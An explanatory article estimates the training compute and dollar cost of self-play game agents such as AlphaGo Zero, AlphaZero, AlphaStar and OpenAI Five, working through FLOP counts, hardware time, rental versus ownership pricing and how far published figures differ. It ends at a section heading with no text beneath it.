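# The compute cost of training self-play game agents, and how to forecast it ten years ahead

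## How self-play training works and where its compute goes

In self-play, a program learns a game by playing against copies or earlier versions of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) improves by acting and receiving rewards. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) reports strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games, and lists heavy computing requirements among the method's limitations. The best-known self-play agents are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game programs; OpenAI Five, which plays the team video game Dota 2; and AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. They needed far more play than a human could fit into a lifetime, and the most expensive of them used millions of dollars' worth of computing.

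### One cycle of an AlphaZero-type learner

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the cycle for AlphaGo Zero. The cycle trains a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in a board position s and outputs a probability p for every move and a single value v, an estimate of who will win. The parameters and the play both start out random.

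The program does not simply play the network's favourite move. It runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations through many passes, or simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree, at every step taking the move a with the largest Q(s,a) + U(s,a). Q is the average value found so far behind that move, and

U(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) ÷ (1 + N(s,a)),

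where P is the network's probability for the move, N counts the earlier simulations through it, the sum runs over all moves b from the position, and c is a constant. U is large for a move that the network rates highly and the search has hardly tried. When the simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates that position once, and the search carries the value back up the path to update the averages. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move and then chose according to how many had gone through each candidate.

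Search adds a great deal of strength. In DeepMind's internal tournament a larger AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 with search, while its bare network rated 3,055, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Training closes part of that gap. For every position in a finished game the program stores the search's move probabilities π and the eventual winner z (+1 or −1), and then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

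l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + k‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the parameters small. The network learns to produce in one evaluation an answer close to the one the search reached with 1,600 evaluations. The updated network then plays the next games, where it guides the search better and so produces better training targets. In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games and made 700,000 network updates, each using 2,048 positions.

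AlphaGo Zero also spent compute on test matches, in which a new network replaced the current best only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, dropped this test for AlphaZero and halved the search to 800 simulations a move. They used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, but each game needed its own training run. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well, so every new game requires the compute for another training run.

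### Self-play without search, and leagues

OpenAI Five learned by policy gradient, a method that raises the probability of actions that led to better results than expected. As *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes, the network took the state of the game as input and output probabilities, from which the agent drew an action. It used no search, so each hero's decision took one network evaluation. A Dota 2 game has about 20,000 decision steps, against some 150 moves in Go, so a search of AlphaGo Zero's size at every step would have multiplied the network evaluations in an already long game by 1,600. The agent played its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. Its reward included events such as deaths and gathered resources, which gave it feedback long before the game ended.

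In some games, strategies beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that trains only against its latest version can then keep cycling through strategies without improving overall. To prevent this, AlphaStar's developers used a league, a set of agents that train against one another. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the league had three main agents, three "main exploiters" and six "league exploiters", each trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks). The league therefore used twelve times the compute of a single agent.

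### Why playing costs more than updating

By a rough count, AlphaGo Zero used around 360 times as much arithmetic for playing as for learning. At 200 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, its 4.9 million games took about 1.6 × 10¹² network evaluations. The updates covered 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or 1.4 × 10⁹ positions. Updating on a position takes about three times the arithmetic of evaluating it, because working out how to change the parameters takes roughly two further passes through the network. The updates therefore took as much arithmetic as about 4.3 × 10⁹ evaluations.

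The ratio is the number of evaluations behind each stored position, divided by three times the number of times training uses that position. Both numbers are design choices. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a chess program on eight consumer graphics processors (GPUs). The run used an estimated 100 billion simulations and showed positions to the network 837 million times during training, which gives a ratio of about 40 to 1. It ran about 500 simulations for each position and trained on each one four times, while AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 and trained on each about one and a half times.

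Most of the hardware also goes to generating games. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and 64 to update the network, but the 64 were a newer generation, so the chip counts do not give the ratio of operations. The Go program KataGo allows a cleaner comparison because all its GPUs were the same model. It used 24 for self-play for most of the run, two for test matches and one or two for training (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*).

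A learner of this type needs so many games because each game provides little information about who was winning. The search gives every position its own move probabilities, but the value prediction has, in Wu's words, "only one noisy binary result per entire game" to learn from, so two hundred positions from one game all get the same value label.

Without search, generating games still costs more than updating the network, but the gap is smaller. For OpenAI Five, Berner and colleagues report that roughly 30% of the money went to the GPUs that updated the network, 30% to the GPUs that chose actions, 30% to the ordinary processors (CPUs) that ran Dota 2, and 10% to overhead. They also found that using each piece of experience even two or three times could halve the speed of learning, so the system had to keep producing fresh games. Their headline compute figure covers only the updates, so anyone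 comparing published totals has to check whether they include the compute used to generate games.

### Units and measures

Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines one FLOP as a single arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures its speed. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. People often round it to 10²⁰, which overstates it by 16%. Training compute is the total FLOP used in a training run, including those used to generate games.

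Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a program achieves. It tends to be low in self-play because the GPU must wait while a CPU advances games and searches game trees. On a machine limited to 24 CPU cores, Braun more than doubled search throughput just by handing work to the GPUs more efficiently. OpenAI Five may have had the same problem. Updating the network should take about three times as much arithmetic as choosing actions, but the GPUs for each task cost about the same in total, which suggests that those choosing actions did much less useful work per chip.

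Elo ratings measure strength. If player A has rating R_A and player B has R_B, A's expected score per game is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400)).

A 200-point rating lead gives an expected score of 0.76. The 2017 AlphaZero paper prints the formula with e in place of 10, which would give 0.62 and contradicts the 75% that the AlphaGo Zero paper states for the same gap, so the base-10 version is the right one. A rating also depends on the network's search budget. Braun's final network scored 1,658 with no search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches a move, so a claim that two agents are equally strong means little unless both search budgets are known.

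Sample efficiency is how little play an agent needs to reach a given strength, and compute efficiency is how little training compute it needs. A change that improves one can worsen the other. KataGo made a full search on only a quarter of its turns and a quick one on the others, which made its games slightly worse but let it finish more of them. When Wu removed this method, training took about 1.37 times as long to reach the same strength. Braun tried a similar method in chess and abandoned it. Chess games are shorter, so each result takes less compute to produce, and the quick searches used compute on positions that the trainer then discarded.

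### The cost identity

The price of a training run breaks down as follows:

dollars = (games × decisions per game × FLOP per decision) ÷ (FLOP obtained per dollar) + cost of network updates + cost of running the game itself.

A hypothetical training run plays one million Go games of 200 moves each, with 800 evaluations per move by a network of AlphaZero's size (20 blocks of two layers, 256 channels wide). Each layer does 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 multiplications and the same number of additions at each of the board's 361 points, so one evaluation takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Each move then takes 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and all the games together take 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 32 petaflop/s-days. If a chip has a peak of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, runs at 30% utilisation and rents for $1 an hour, a dollar buys 1.08 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the games cost about $25,000. Using every position twice in training adds about $190. Applying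 the rules of Go takes almost no compute, whereas simulating Dota 2 takes a substantial amount.

Algorithms can change the terms in the top line of the identity. Better learning targets reduce the number of games, and a smaller network or a shallower search reduces the FLOP per decision. Algorithms can also change the number of decisions per game. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) started some games from positions the agent had misjudged rather than from the empty board, and gained an average of 77 Elo over plain AlphaZero across three small-board games. Algorithms also change how many updates a run needs.

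Hardware affects how many FLOP a dollar buys, which is price-performance (peak operations per dollar) multiplied by utilisation. Chip makers and rental markets set price-performance. Utilisation depends on how well the program fits the chip, and good engineering can raise it even on hardware that is years old. Faster processors and more efficient game code both lower the cost of running the game.

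Gains in separate factors multiply, but only for the part of the cost they affect. GPUs made up 60% of OpenAI Five's budget, so even free GPUs would have cut the total cost by only a factor of 2.5. Savings can also be smaller when parts of the system run at the same time. When Braun cut about 14% of the search, the training cycle became only about 3% faster, because most of that search had been running alongside the updates. The identity also gives the cost of only one run. The $43.20 in rental that Braun reports covers the final run but not the experiments that led to its recipe.

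### Moore's law, and two different questions about cost

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It doesn't directly describe cost, so using it as a cost baseline means assuming that the price of a fixed computation halves each time the transistor count doubles. With a doubling time T, the price then falls by a factor of 2^(t/T) over a period t. A 24-month doubling time gives a factor of 2⁵, or 32, over ten years, which is a fall of about 29% a year. People also quote Moore's law with an 18-month doubling time, which gives a factor of about 100, or 37% a year. A run that costs $1 million today would cost about $31,000 in ten years with the 24-month figure and about $10,000 with the 18-month figure, so whether a cost trend has beaten Moore's law can depend on which doubling time is used.

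Self-play does better than the 32-fold baseline only if its gains from algorithms, utilisation and price-performance multiply to more than 32. If price-performance improved tenfold in a decade, for example, algorithms and utilisation would together need to contribute another factor of 3.2 to match the baseline.

The compute needed to reach a fixed strength has fallen, while the compute used in the largest training runs has grown. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found a 300,000-fold increase between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. Moore's law would give about a sixfold increase over the same period. Much of the growth came from developers using more chips, and OpenAI expected cost to limit this eventually. Meanwhile, Wu surpassed the strength of ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, using fewer than 30 GPUs, where Facebook had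 used 2,000 of the same type. Because the growth of record runs partly reflects developers' willingness to spend more, it can't be used as the rate for forecasting what it will cost to reach AlphaZero's level of play in ten years.

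## Counting the compute behind the landmark systems

OpenAI published a compute total for OpenAI Five. For AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and AlphaStar, DeepMind published the ingredients, such as the number of games or chips, and left the multiplication to others. There are two ways to do it. The first is to count operations:

training compute ≈ games × moves per game × simulations per move × FLOP per network evaluation.

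This covers only the playing, which in a search-based learner is nearly everything. The second way is to count hardware time:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation.

*AI and compute* (2018), the OpenAI analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that produced the 300,000-fold growth figure, used both methods. They counted operations where a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise they estimated compute from hardware time, usually assuming 33% utilisation for GPUs and 17% for CPUs. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. For a 2016 system that searched for network designs, they gave 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. Amodei and Hernandez said they aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

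Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, also prefers to count operations, because estimating compute from hardware usually requires guessing the utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts typical utilisation at 30–50% for large distributed training runs. Utilisation in self-play can be well below that.

An accurate compute count matters for forecasting because, if computing costs halve every two years, a starting figure four times too high puts every forecast date off by four years.

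### AlphaGo Zero, operation by operation

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, once for three days and once for 40 days with a network twice as deep. The 40-day run produced the strongest version, and Silver and colleagues report 29 million self-play games for that run.

The count starts with the network. Each layer takes about 4.26 × 10⁸ FLOP on a full Go board, and 40 blocks of two layers make 80 layers, so one evaluation takes 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. (The real network has 79 such layers, and the first is much cheaper than the rest. Including that detail lowers the figure by about 2%.) The rest is multiplication:

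- 29 million games × 211 moves = 6.1 × 10⁹ moves
- 6.1 × 10⁹ moves × 1,600 simulations = 9.8 × 10¹² evaluations
- 9.8 × 10¹² evaluations × 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP = 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 3,900 petaflop/s-days.

The 211 moves are an assumption about the length of an average game. The other inputs come from the paper.

The run's 3.1 million updates of 2,048 positions each add 0.2% to the sum. A 400-game test match after every 1,000 updates adds 1.24 million games, or another 4%. These last two items are both far smaller than the uncertainty about game length.

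The same calculation for the three-day run, which used 4.9 million games and a network half as deep, gives 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, about a twelfth as much.

### Why OpenAI's estimate is half as large

The chart in OpenAI's *AI and compute* shows AlphaGo Zero at roughly 1,800 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. This is consistent with the analysis's headline figure of a 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet, since 300,000 times AlexNet's 0.0058 petaflop/s-days is 1,740. The count above is 2.1 times higher than the chart's figure. The appendix works through eleven systems but not AlphaGo Zero, so we have to infer the reason for the gap.

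Game length probably explains part of it. AlphaGo Zero resigned clearly lost games to save compute, so its average self-play game was shorter than one played out in full. It played a random 10% of games to the end regardless, to check that it wasn't resigning too early.

The 2017 AlphaZero paper by Silver, Hubert and colleagues gives enough data to estimate roughly how much shorter the games were. In Go, AlphaZero played 21 million games in 34 hours on 5,000 TPUs, spending 200 milliseconds on each move. If each TPU ran one search at a time, they made 3.1 × 10⁹ moves in total, or 146 per game. The same calculation gives 92 moves for chess and about 112 for shogi, counting each player's turn as one move. These lengths are plausible, which supports the assumption of one search per TPU. Using 146 moves per game instead of 211 lowers the estimate of AlphaGo Zero's total compute to 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP,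 or 2,700 petaflop/s-days.

Some simulations also need no new evaluation. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the program scores the position by the rules. The 40-day run used a transposition table, which stores positions so that the program can recognise one it has already reached through a different order of moves. The program also kept the useful part of its search tree from one move to the next. If the 1,600 simulations include visits carried over this way, each move needed fewer new evaluations. These savings would have to remove about a third of the evaluations to bring 2,700 down to 1,800, which is possible, but the paper does not give the numbers needed to check.

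A simpler explanation is a counting error. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one combined step, and counting that step as one operation halves the total. Half of 3,900 is about 1,900, which is close to OpenAI's figure. But Amodei and Hernandez say they count the two separately, so this error would have contradicted their own method.

Whatever the cause, the gap is within the accuracy that Amodei and Hernandez claimed. The 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP estimate is best treated as the top of a range that starts at 1.6 × 10²³. Both ends are consistent with Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, which lists AlphaGo Zero and the closely related AlphaGo Master as the first two models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP.

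### AlphaZero's three training runs

Each of AlphaZero's three runs used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to generate games. Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go. Generating the chess games would have taken one of these chips about five years, although *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) remarks that chess "only required 9 hours of training".

The calculation uses the same method as before, with 800 simulations per move and a 20-block network. Each evaluation takes less compute on a smaller board because the network repeats its arithmetic at every point. One evaluation takes about 3.0 × 10⁹ FLOP for the 64 squares of a chess board, 3.8 × 10⁹ for the 81 squares of a shogi board and 1.7 × 10¹⁰ for the 361 points of a Go board. With the game lengths inferred above, the chess run comes to about 1.0 × 10²² FLOP, the shogi run to 0.8 × 10²² and the Go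 run to 4.2 × 10²².

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI, cites an estimate that in Go, AlphaZero used 4.4 times fewer FLOP than AlphaGo Zero. Dividing AlphaGo Zero's 1,800 petaflop/s-days by 4.4 gives about 410 petaflop/s-days for AlphaZero, or 3.5 × 10²² FLOP. This independent figure is within 20% of the count.

AlphaZero also shows how to check the two methods against each other. A count of operations cannot exceed what the chips could have done at full speed. A first-generation TPU has a peak of 9.2 × 10¹³ operations per second. At 211 moves per game, each chip in the Go run would have had to sustain 9.9 × 10¹³, which is impossible. At 146 moves, each needed to sustain 6.8 × 10¹³, or 74% of the peak. That is high but plausible, because these chips only evaluated positions, at the low numerical precision Google designed them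 for.

The 4.4-fold reduction for Go applies only to the 34-hour run. It comes from an analysis that OpenAI published seven months before DeepMind's AlphaZero paper appeared in *Science* in December 2018. That paper reported 13 days of training for Go, about nine times as long. On the same 5,000 chips, the longer run probably used about as much compute as AlphaGo Zero or more.

### AlphaStar, by hardware time

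Counting operations is much harder for AlphaStar because its network combines several kinds of layer and the work per decision depends on how many units are on the map. Hardware time is easier to count. The league's 12 agents each used 32 TPUs for 44 days, a total of 1.46 × 10⁹ TPU-seconds. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) identifies them as third-generation TPUs.

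The next step is the peak speed, and here the word "TPU" causes trouble. Google rented out third-generation TPUs as boards with four chips and eight cores, and rated a board at 420 × 10¹² FLOP/s. If AlphaStar's 32 TPUs were boards, then at 33% utilisation:

1.46 × 10⁹ seconds × 420 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.33 = 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP.

If they were single chips, the total is a quarter of that, about 5 × 10²² FLOP.

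The description of the infrastructure shows that the 32 units per agent were boards, not single chips. For each agent, 16 eight-core devices chose the actions and a learner with 128 cores updated the network. Together they had 256 cores, the number on 32 boards. Thirty-two single chips would have had only 64 cores, fewer than the learner alone. The Register (2019) likewise reported 384 units with eight cores each, and 384 is 12 times 32.

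This leaves utilisation as the weak point, because the 33% is a general rule of thumb, not a measurement of AlphaStar. The learner's speed gives a rough lower bound. It processed about 50,000 agent steps per second with a network of 139 million weights. If the network used every weight once per step, the learner needed at least 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, less than 1% of its peak. The true figure was higher because the network applied some of the same weights to every unit it could see, but these figures are not evidence that it reached 33%. The devices that chose actions did even less arithmetic, because they evaluated the network without updating it.

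The estimate of 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaStar is more likely too high than too low. If utilisation was below 16%, the total falls under 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI lists no game-playing model above 10²³ FLOP after AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which implies that its estimate for AlphaStar is below that threshold.

Neither version of the sum includes the processors that ran StarCraft II. Each agent played 16,000 matches at once on the equivalent of 150 CPUs with 28 cores each, or about 50,000 cores for all 12 agents. Both versions also leave out the first stage of training, in which the agents learned to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games.

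### OpenAI Five, by its developers' own count

Berner and colleagues report 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, for the version of OpenAI Five that beat the Dota 2 world champions on 13 April 2019. For each stretch of training between major changes, they multiplied the number of update steps by the number of GPUs and by the operations per step, which their software counted. The network had about 159 million parameters by the end. OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months because of restarts and reversals, and used up to 1,536 GPUs for updates. OpenAI says it played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in that time.

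Two other published totals are 800 petaflop/s-days, from OpenAI's April 2019 announcement, and 820, which the paper gives for when OpenAI switched the system off, nine days after the match.

All these totals cover only the updates, leaving out the GPUs that chose actions and the CPUs that ran the game. OpenAI Five used each piece of experience about once, so choosing actions added about a third to the arithmetic of the updates, which brings the estimated total to roughly 1,000 petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10²² FLOP. The game simulation should be reported as CPU time because it consists mostly of ordinary program logic, which has no natural equivalent in FLOP.

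The published figure for OpenAI Five, 6.7 × 10²² FLOP, lies between two estimates based on how much it played. The program acted 7.5 times per second of game time, so its 45,000 years of play contain 1.1 × 10¹³ time steps. At each step it controlled five heroes per team, and learning from one hero's decision takes about six FLOP per parameter, two to evaluate the network and four to update it. That comes to 5 × 10²² FLOP if the program learned from one team in each game, and 1 × 10²³ if it learned from both.

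It is also unclear what counts as one run. Berner and colleagues repeatedly changed the network or moved to a new version of Dota 2 and carried over the trained parameters, a procedure they call surgery. If they had instead restarted from scratch after five months, the hardware would have done the same amount of work, but the usual convention would have left the first five months out of the total. They advise taking the number "with a large grain of salt" for this reason. The figures for AlphaGo Zero differ because its training ran from start to finish without human intervention.

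### Where estimates go wrong

One common error is to assume that a program ran at its chips' peak speed. For AlphaStar this gives 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which would wrongly put its training compute far above that of the other three systems. Measuring the speed is the best way to avoid this error. In October 2017 the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto rebuilt AlphaGo Zero's 40-block network and timed it on a consumer graphics card. *Zero performance* (Pascutto, 2017) reports a speed that works out at 172 evaluations per second, or 5.8 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about half of the card's peak. One move took 9.3 seconds, so 29 million games of 200 moves would have taken the card 1,700 years.

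Pascutto had at first expected seven years, because the AlphaGo Zero paper mentions 64 GPUs, and 64 GPUs running for 40 days is seven GPU-years. He asked the other members of his mailing list to find the factor of 100 or more that he must have missed. The 64 GPUs had only updated the network, and a far larger set of machines had played the games. Leaving out game generation made his estimate about 240 times too low. The same omission would leave out only a quarter of the total for OpenAI Five, which chose its moves without search.

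Confusing different versions of a system can do as much damage as either of these. AlphaGo Zero's two runs differ by a factor of twelve. OpenAI Five had played about 10,000 years by August 2018, when it lost to professional teams, and OpenAI then increased its training compute eightfold before the victory of April 2019. (The team later trained another version from scratch, for which it published a separate total.)

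AlphaStar also exists in two versions. DeepMind (2019) reported that the preliminary version of January 2019 used 14 days of training and 16 TPUs per agent. That is about a sixth of the final version's hardware time per agent. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the final league started only from agents that had learned by imitation, whereas the earlier work had reused agents from past experiments. The 14 days therefore exclude part of the January version's training.

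In league training, it is also easy to overcount the agents being trained. AlphaStar's final league produced almost 900 players, but Vinyals and colleagues trained only 12 agents at any time. The rest were frozen copies that served as opponents. Multiplying the hardware per agent by 900 instead of 12 makes the estimate 75 times too high.

Epoch AI grades its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, each with 90% confidence. The last column of the table shows grades on the same scale for the figures worked out above.

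| Training run | Play | Hardware | Training compute (FLOP) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million games | 64 GPUs for updates; number of self-play chips not stated | 2–3 × 10²² | Within a factor of 3 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million games | Number of self-play chips not stated | 1.6–3.3 × 10²³ | Within a factor of 3 |
| AlphaZero, chess, 9 hours | 44 million games | 5,000 TPUs for play, 64 for updates | 1.0 × 10²² | Within a factor of 3 |
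| AlphaZero, shogi, 12 hours | 24 million games | Same | 0.8 × 10²² | Within a factor of 3 |
| AlphaZero, Go, 34 hours | 21 million games | Same | 3.5–4.2 × 10²² | Within a factor of 3 |
| AlphaStar, final version, 44 days | 16,000 matches at a time for each of 12 agents | 384 four-chip TPU boards, about 50,000 CPU cores | 2 × 10²³ at 33% utilisation | Within a factor of 10, probably too high |
| OpenAI Five, April 2019, 180 days | About 45,000 years | Up to 1,536 GPUs for updates, about as many for play, plus CPUs | 6.7 × 10²² for updates; about 9 × 10²² with play | Updates within 10%; total within a factor of 3 |

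## Turning compute into a price

Published prices for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run range from $1.5 million to $35 million, although estimates of its compute differ by only a factor of two. Most of the spread comes from what people chose to price. They can price rented or purchased hardware, use rates from the year of the run or today's, count one run or the whole project, and include or exclude CPUs, electricity and staff.

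### Renting and owning

The simplest price is a rental bill:

cost = chips × hours × rental price per chip-hour.

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) treats this as an upper bound for developers with their own hardware, because the rental price includes the provider's profit. An owner can instead charge the run for the part of the hardware's life that it used up:

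hardware cost = chips × price per chip × (training time ÷ service life).

A $10,000 chip with a two-year service life adds about $550 to the cost of a 40-day run. The formula doesn't include electricity, which Epoch AI estimated at about 20% of the hardware cost for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. It also leaves out switches and cables.

If only the total FLOP are known, one can estimate the hardware cost by dividing them by the FLOP that a dollar of hardware delivers over its life, which is peak FLOP/s per dollar × utilisation × service life in seconds. Epoch AI assumed 35% utilisation and two years of service, and took peak FLOP/s per dollar from a trend across 470 GPU models. It estimated that AlphaGo Zero's training, which used 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, cost $1.5 million in 2020 dollars, excluding electricity, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

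In February 2018 Google began renting out Cloud TPUs, each with a peak of 180 × 10¹² FLOP/s, for $6.50 an hour. At 33% utilisation, a dollar bought 3.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so renting cost nearly seven times as much per FLOP as owning.

The machine that hosts the chips adds little to the cost of training a board-game agent. Google Cloud's *Cloud TPU pricing* gives an example in which ten hours cost $45 for the Cloud TPU and $0.95 for its host. For OpenAI Five, however, the CPUs that ran Dota 2 accounted for about 30% of the cost.

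### Which year's prices

Rental prices can change a lot within the life of one chip. The same Google example uses $4.50 an hour rather than $6.50. Google Cloud (2018) also introduced a 70% discount for "preemptible" TPUs, meaning ones that Google could take back at any time. Such interruptions do little harm to self-play, because an interrupted machine loses only its unfinished games.

Adjusting the original price of a training run for inflation gives the developer's bill in today's money, while repricing the run on newer chips gives the cost of repeating it now. At the hypothetical rate used earlier for a million Go games ($1 an hour for 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 30% utilisation), AlphaGo Zero's three-day run of 2.8 × 10²² FLOP would cost about $260,000. A forecast that starts from a repriced figure has to start its hardware trend from the date of the new prices, or it will count the same fall in chip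 prices twice.

### AlphaGo Zero's three-day run

DeepMind did not publish the number of chips that generated AlphaGo Zero's games. The essay *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) infers it from the pace of play:

- 4.9 million games × 211 moves = 1.03 × 10⁹ moves
- 1.03 × 10⁹ moves × 0.4 seconds = 4.1 × 10⁸ machine-seconds
- 4.1 × 10⁸ machine-seconds ÷ 259,200 seconds in 72 hours = 1,595 machines
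- 1,595 machines × 4 TPUs = 6,380 TPUs
- 6,380 TPUs × 72 hours × $6.50 = $2.99 million.

The sum leaves out salaries and the 64 GPUs and 19 CPUs that updated the network. It also applies a 2018 price to a run that DeepMind had finished by October 2017, before anyone could rent a TPU.

The fourth step is the weak one. Silver and colleagues give four TPUs for the machine that played AlphaGo Zero's match against an earlier AlphaGo, not for the machines that generated training games. The speed of play suggests that each training game used one TPU. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds. AlphaZero, with a network of the same size, ran 800 in 0.2 seconds, which is the same rate, and its published totals are consistent with one TPU per search. Generating AlphaGo Zero's training games would then have taken 1,595 TPUs, and renting as many Cloud TPUs would cost about $750,000.

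The last step also has a problem, because $6.50 rented a unit of four chips, according to AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units*. If DeepMind did use 6,380 single chips, they correspond to 1,595 rented units, and the bill is again about $750,000. Making both corrections would be wrong, because it would leave about 400 rented units, each of which would have had to run at one and a half times its peak speed.

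The operation count gives a separate check. Dividing 2.8 × 10²² FLOP by 3.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per dollar gives $850,000, or roughly $0.6–0.9 million given the uncertainty about game length. The $3 million figure would mean that the rented units ran at only 9% of their peak. The better estimate is a little under $1 million at Google's first list price.

### Why $3 million, $10 million and $35 million can all appear

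*How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates the price of the 40-day run by scaling up the price of the three-day run. The longer run played almost six times as many games with a network twice as deep, which brings the rental price to $35.4 million. The same doubts apply to this estimate as to the three-day one, and the operation count suggests $5–10 million instead.

The $10 million figure comes from Carey (2018), *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the research group AI Impacts. It is a rough estimate of the cost of all the computing behind AlphaGo Zero, including experiments before the final run. Carey estimated this cost in two ways, and the two ranges meet at $10 million. The first started from a press report that DeepMind had trained the system on hardware costing as much as $35 million, which other projects also used. After allowing for sharing and for running costs such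 as electricity, Carey arrived at $10–30 million. The second started from the $35 million rental price and assumed that Google's internal costs were a tenth of what it charged customers, which gave about $3 million for the final run and $3–10 million with the earlier experiments.

Neither method is strong. The first charges a large part of the hardware's purchase price to a single project. The second depends on a guessed ratio and a rental price that is probably several times too high.

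The $35 million is the purchase price of hardware that DeepMind still owned when the run ended. If the 40-day run used all of the hardware, and the hardware lasted two years, the run's share would be about $1.9 million, close to the $1.5 million that Epoch AI calculated from GPU prices. The purchase price is uncertain. Nature's *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* reports an estimate of $25 million from Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, for just four TPUs. That would be about $6 million per chip, which is not believable, so the estimate presumably covers many more machines.

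| Figure | What it prices | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $3.0 million | Three-day run | Rental at $6.50 per TPU-hour, probably about four times too high |
| $35.4 million | 40-day run | The same rental calculation, scaled up |
| About $10 million | 40-day run and earlier experiments | Carey's estimate of DeepMind's own cost |
| $25 million or $35 million | Hardware, in the $35 million case shared with other projects | Full purchase price, from press reports |
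| $1.5 million | 40-day run | Share of purchase price in 2020 dollars, without electricity |

### Surgery, or how OpenAI Five kept one run going

Most projects train many agents and publish the last one. OpenAI kept training the same agent for ten months, so its total of 770 petaflop/s-days includes much of the development compute that other published figures leave out.

During those months the team changed the rewards, the network and the information it received, and Valve, the publisher of Dota 2, released new versions of the game. Starting again after each change would have been too expensive. Berner and colleagues instead used surgery to build a modified network that at first played as well as the old one. To widen a layer, for example, they gave the added units random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero, so the new units had no effect on play until training adjusted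 the outgoing weights.

The team performed more than twenty surgeries, about one every two weeks, and had to undo others that failed. One in August 2018 doubled the size of the network's memory layer, which increased the network from 44 million parameters to 157 million. Another change moved the agent to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before it played the world champions.

### Rerun

After the match, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch, using the final version of the game and the final network design from the start. Training ran from 18 May to 12 July 2019 and used 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of OpenAI Five's total. By the end, Rerun was winning over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five. Rerun was still improving, but the team stopped because it had only wanted to check that its final code could reproduce the result.

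OpenAI Five had used 820 petaflop/s-days by the time OpenAI switched it off, and Rerun used another 150, for a total of 970. If OpenAI had published only Rerun's figure, readers would have seen 15% of that total. Counting small trial runs and failed experiments would lower the share further. These figures cover only the network updates, which took about 30% of the money, so a price based on them has to be divided by 0.3 to give the full cost.

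Staff can cost as much as the computing. The OpenAI Five paper has 25 authors. If all of them had worked full-time on the project for ten months, at an assumed $300,000 a year each, they would have added about $6 million to the cost.

Surgery may still have been the cheaper way to develop the agent. Twenty training runs of Rerun's size would have used 3,000 petaflop/s-days and taken 40 months, although Berner and colleagues say they would probably have made fewer changes if each had required a restart. However, the agent that went through surgery levelled off at a lower strength than Rerun reached.

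### Is the fivefold saving algorithmic progress?

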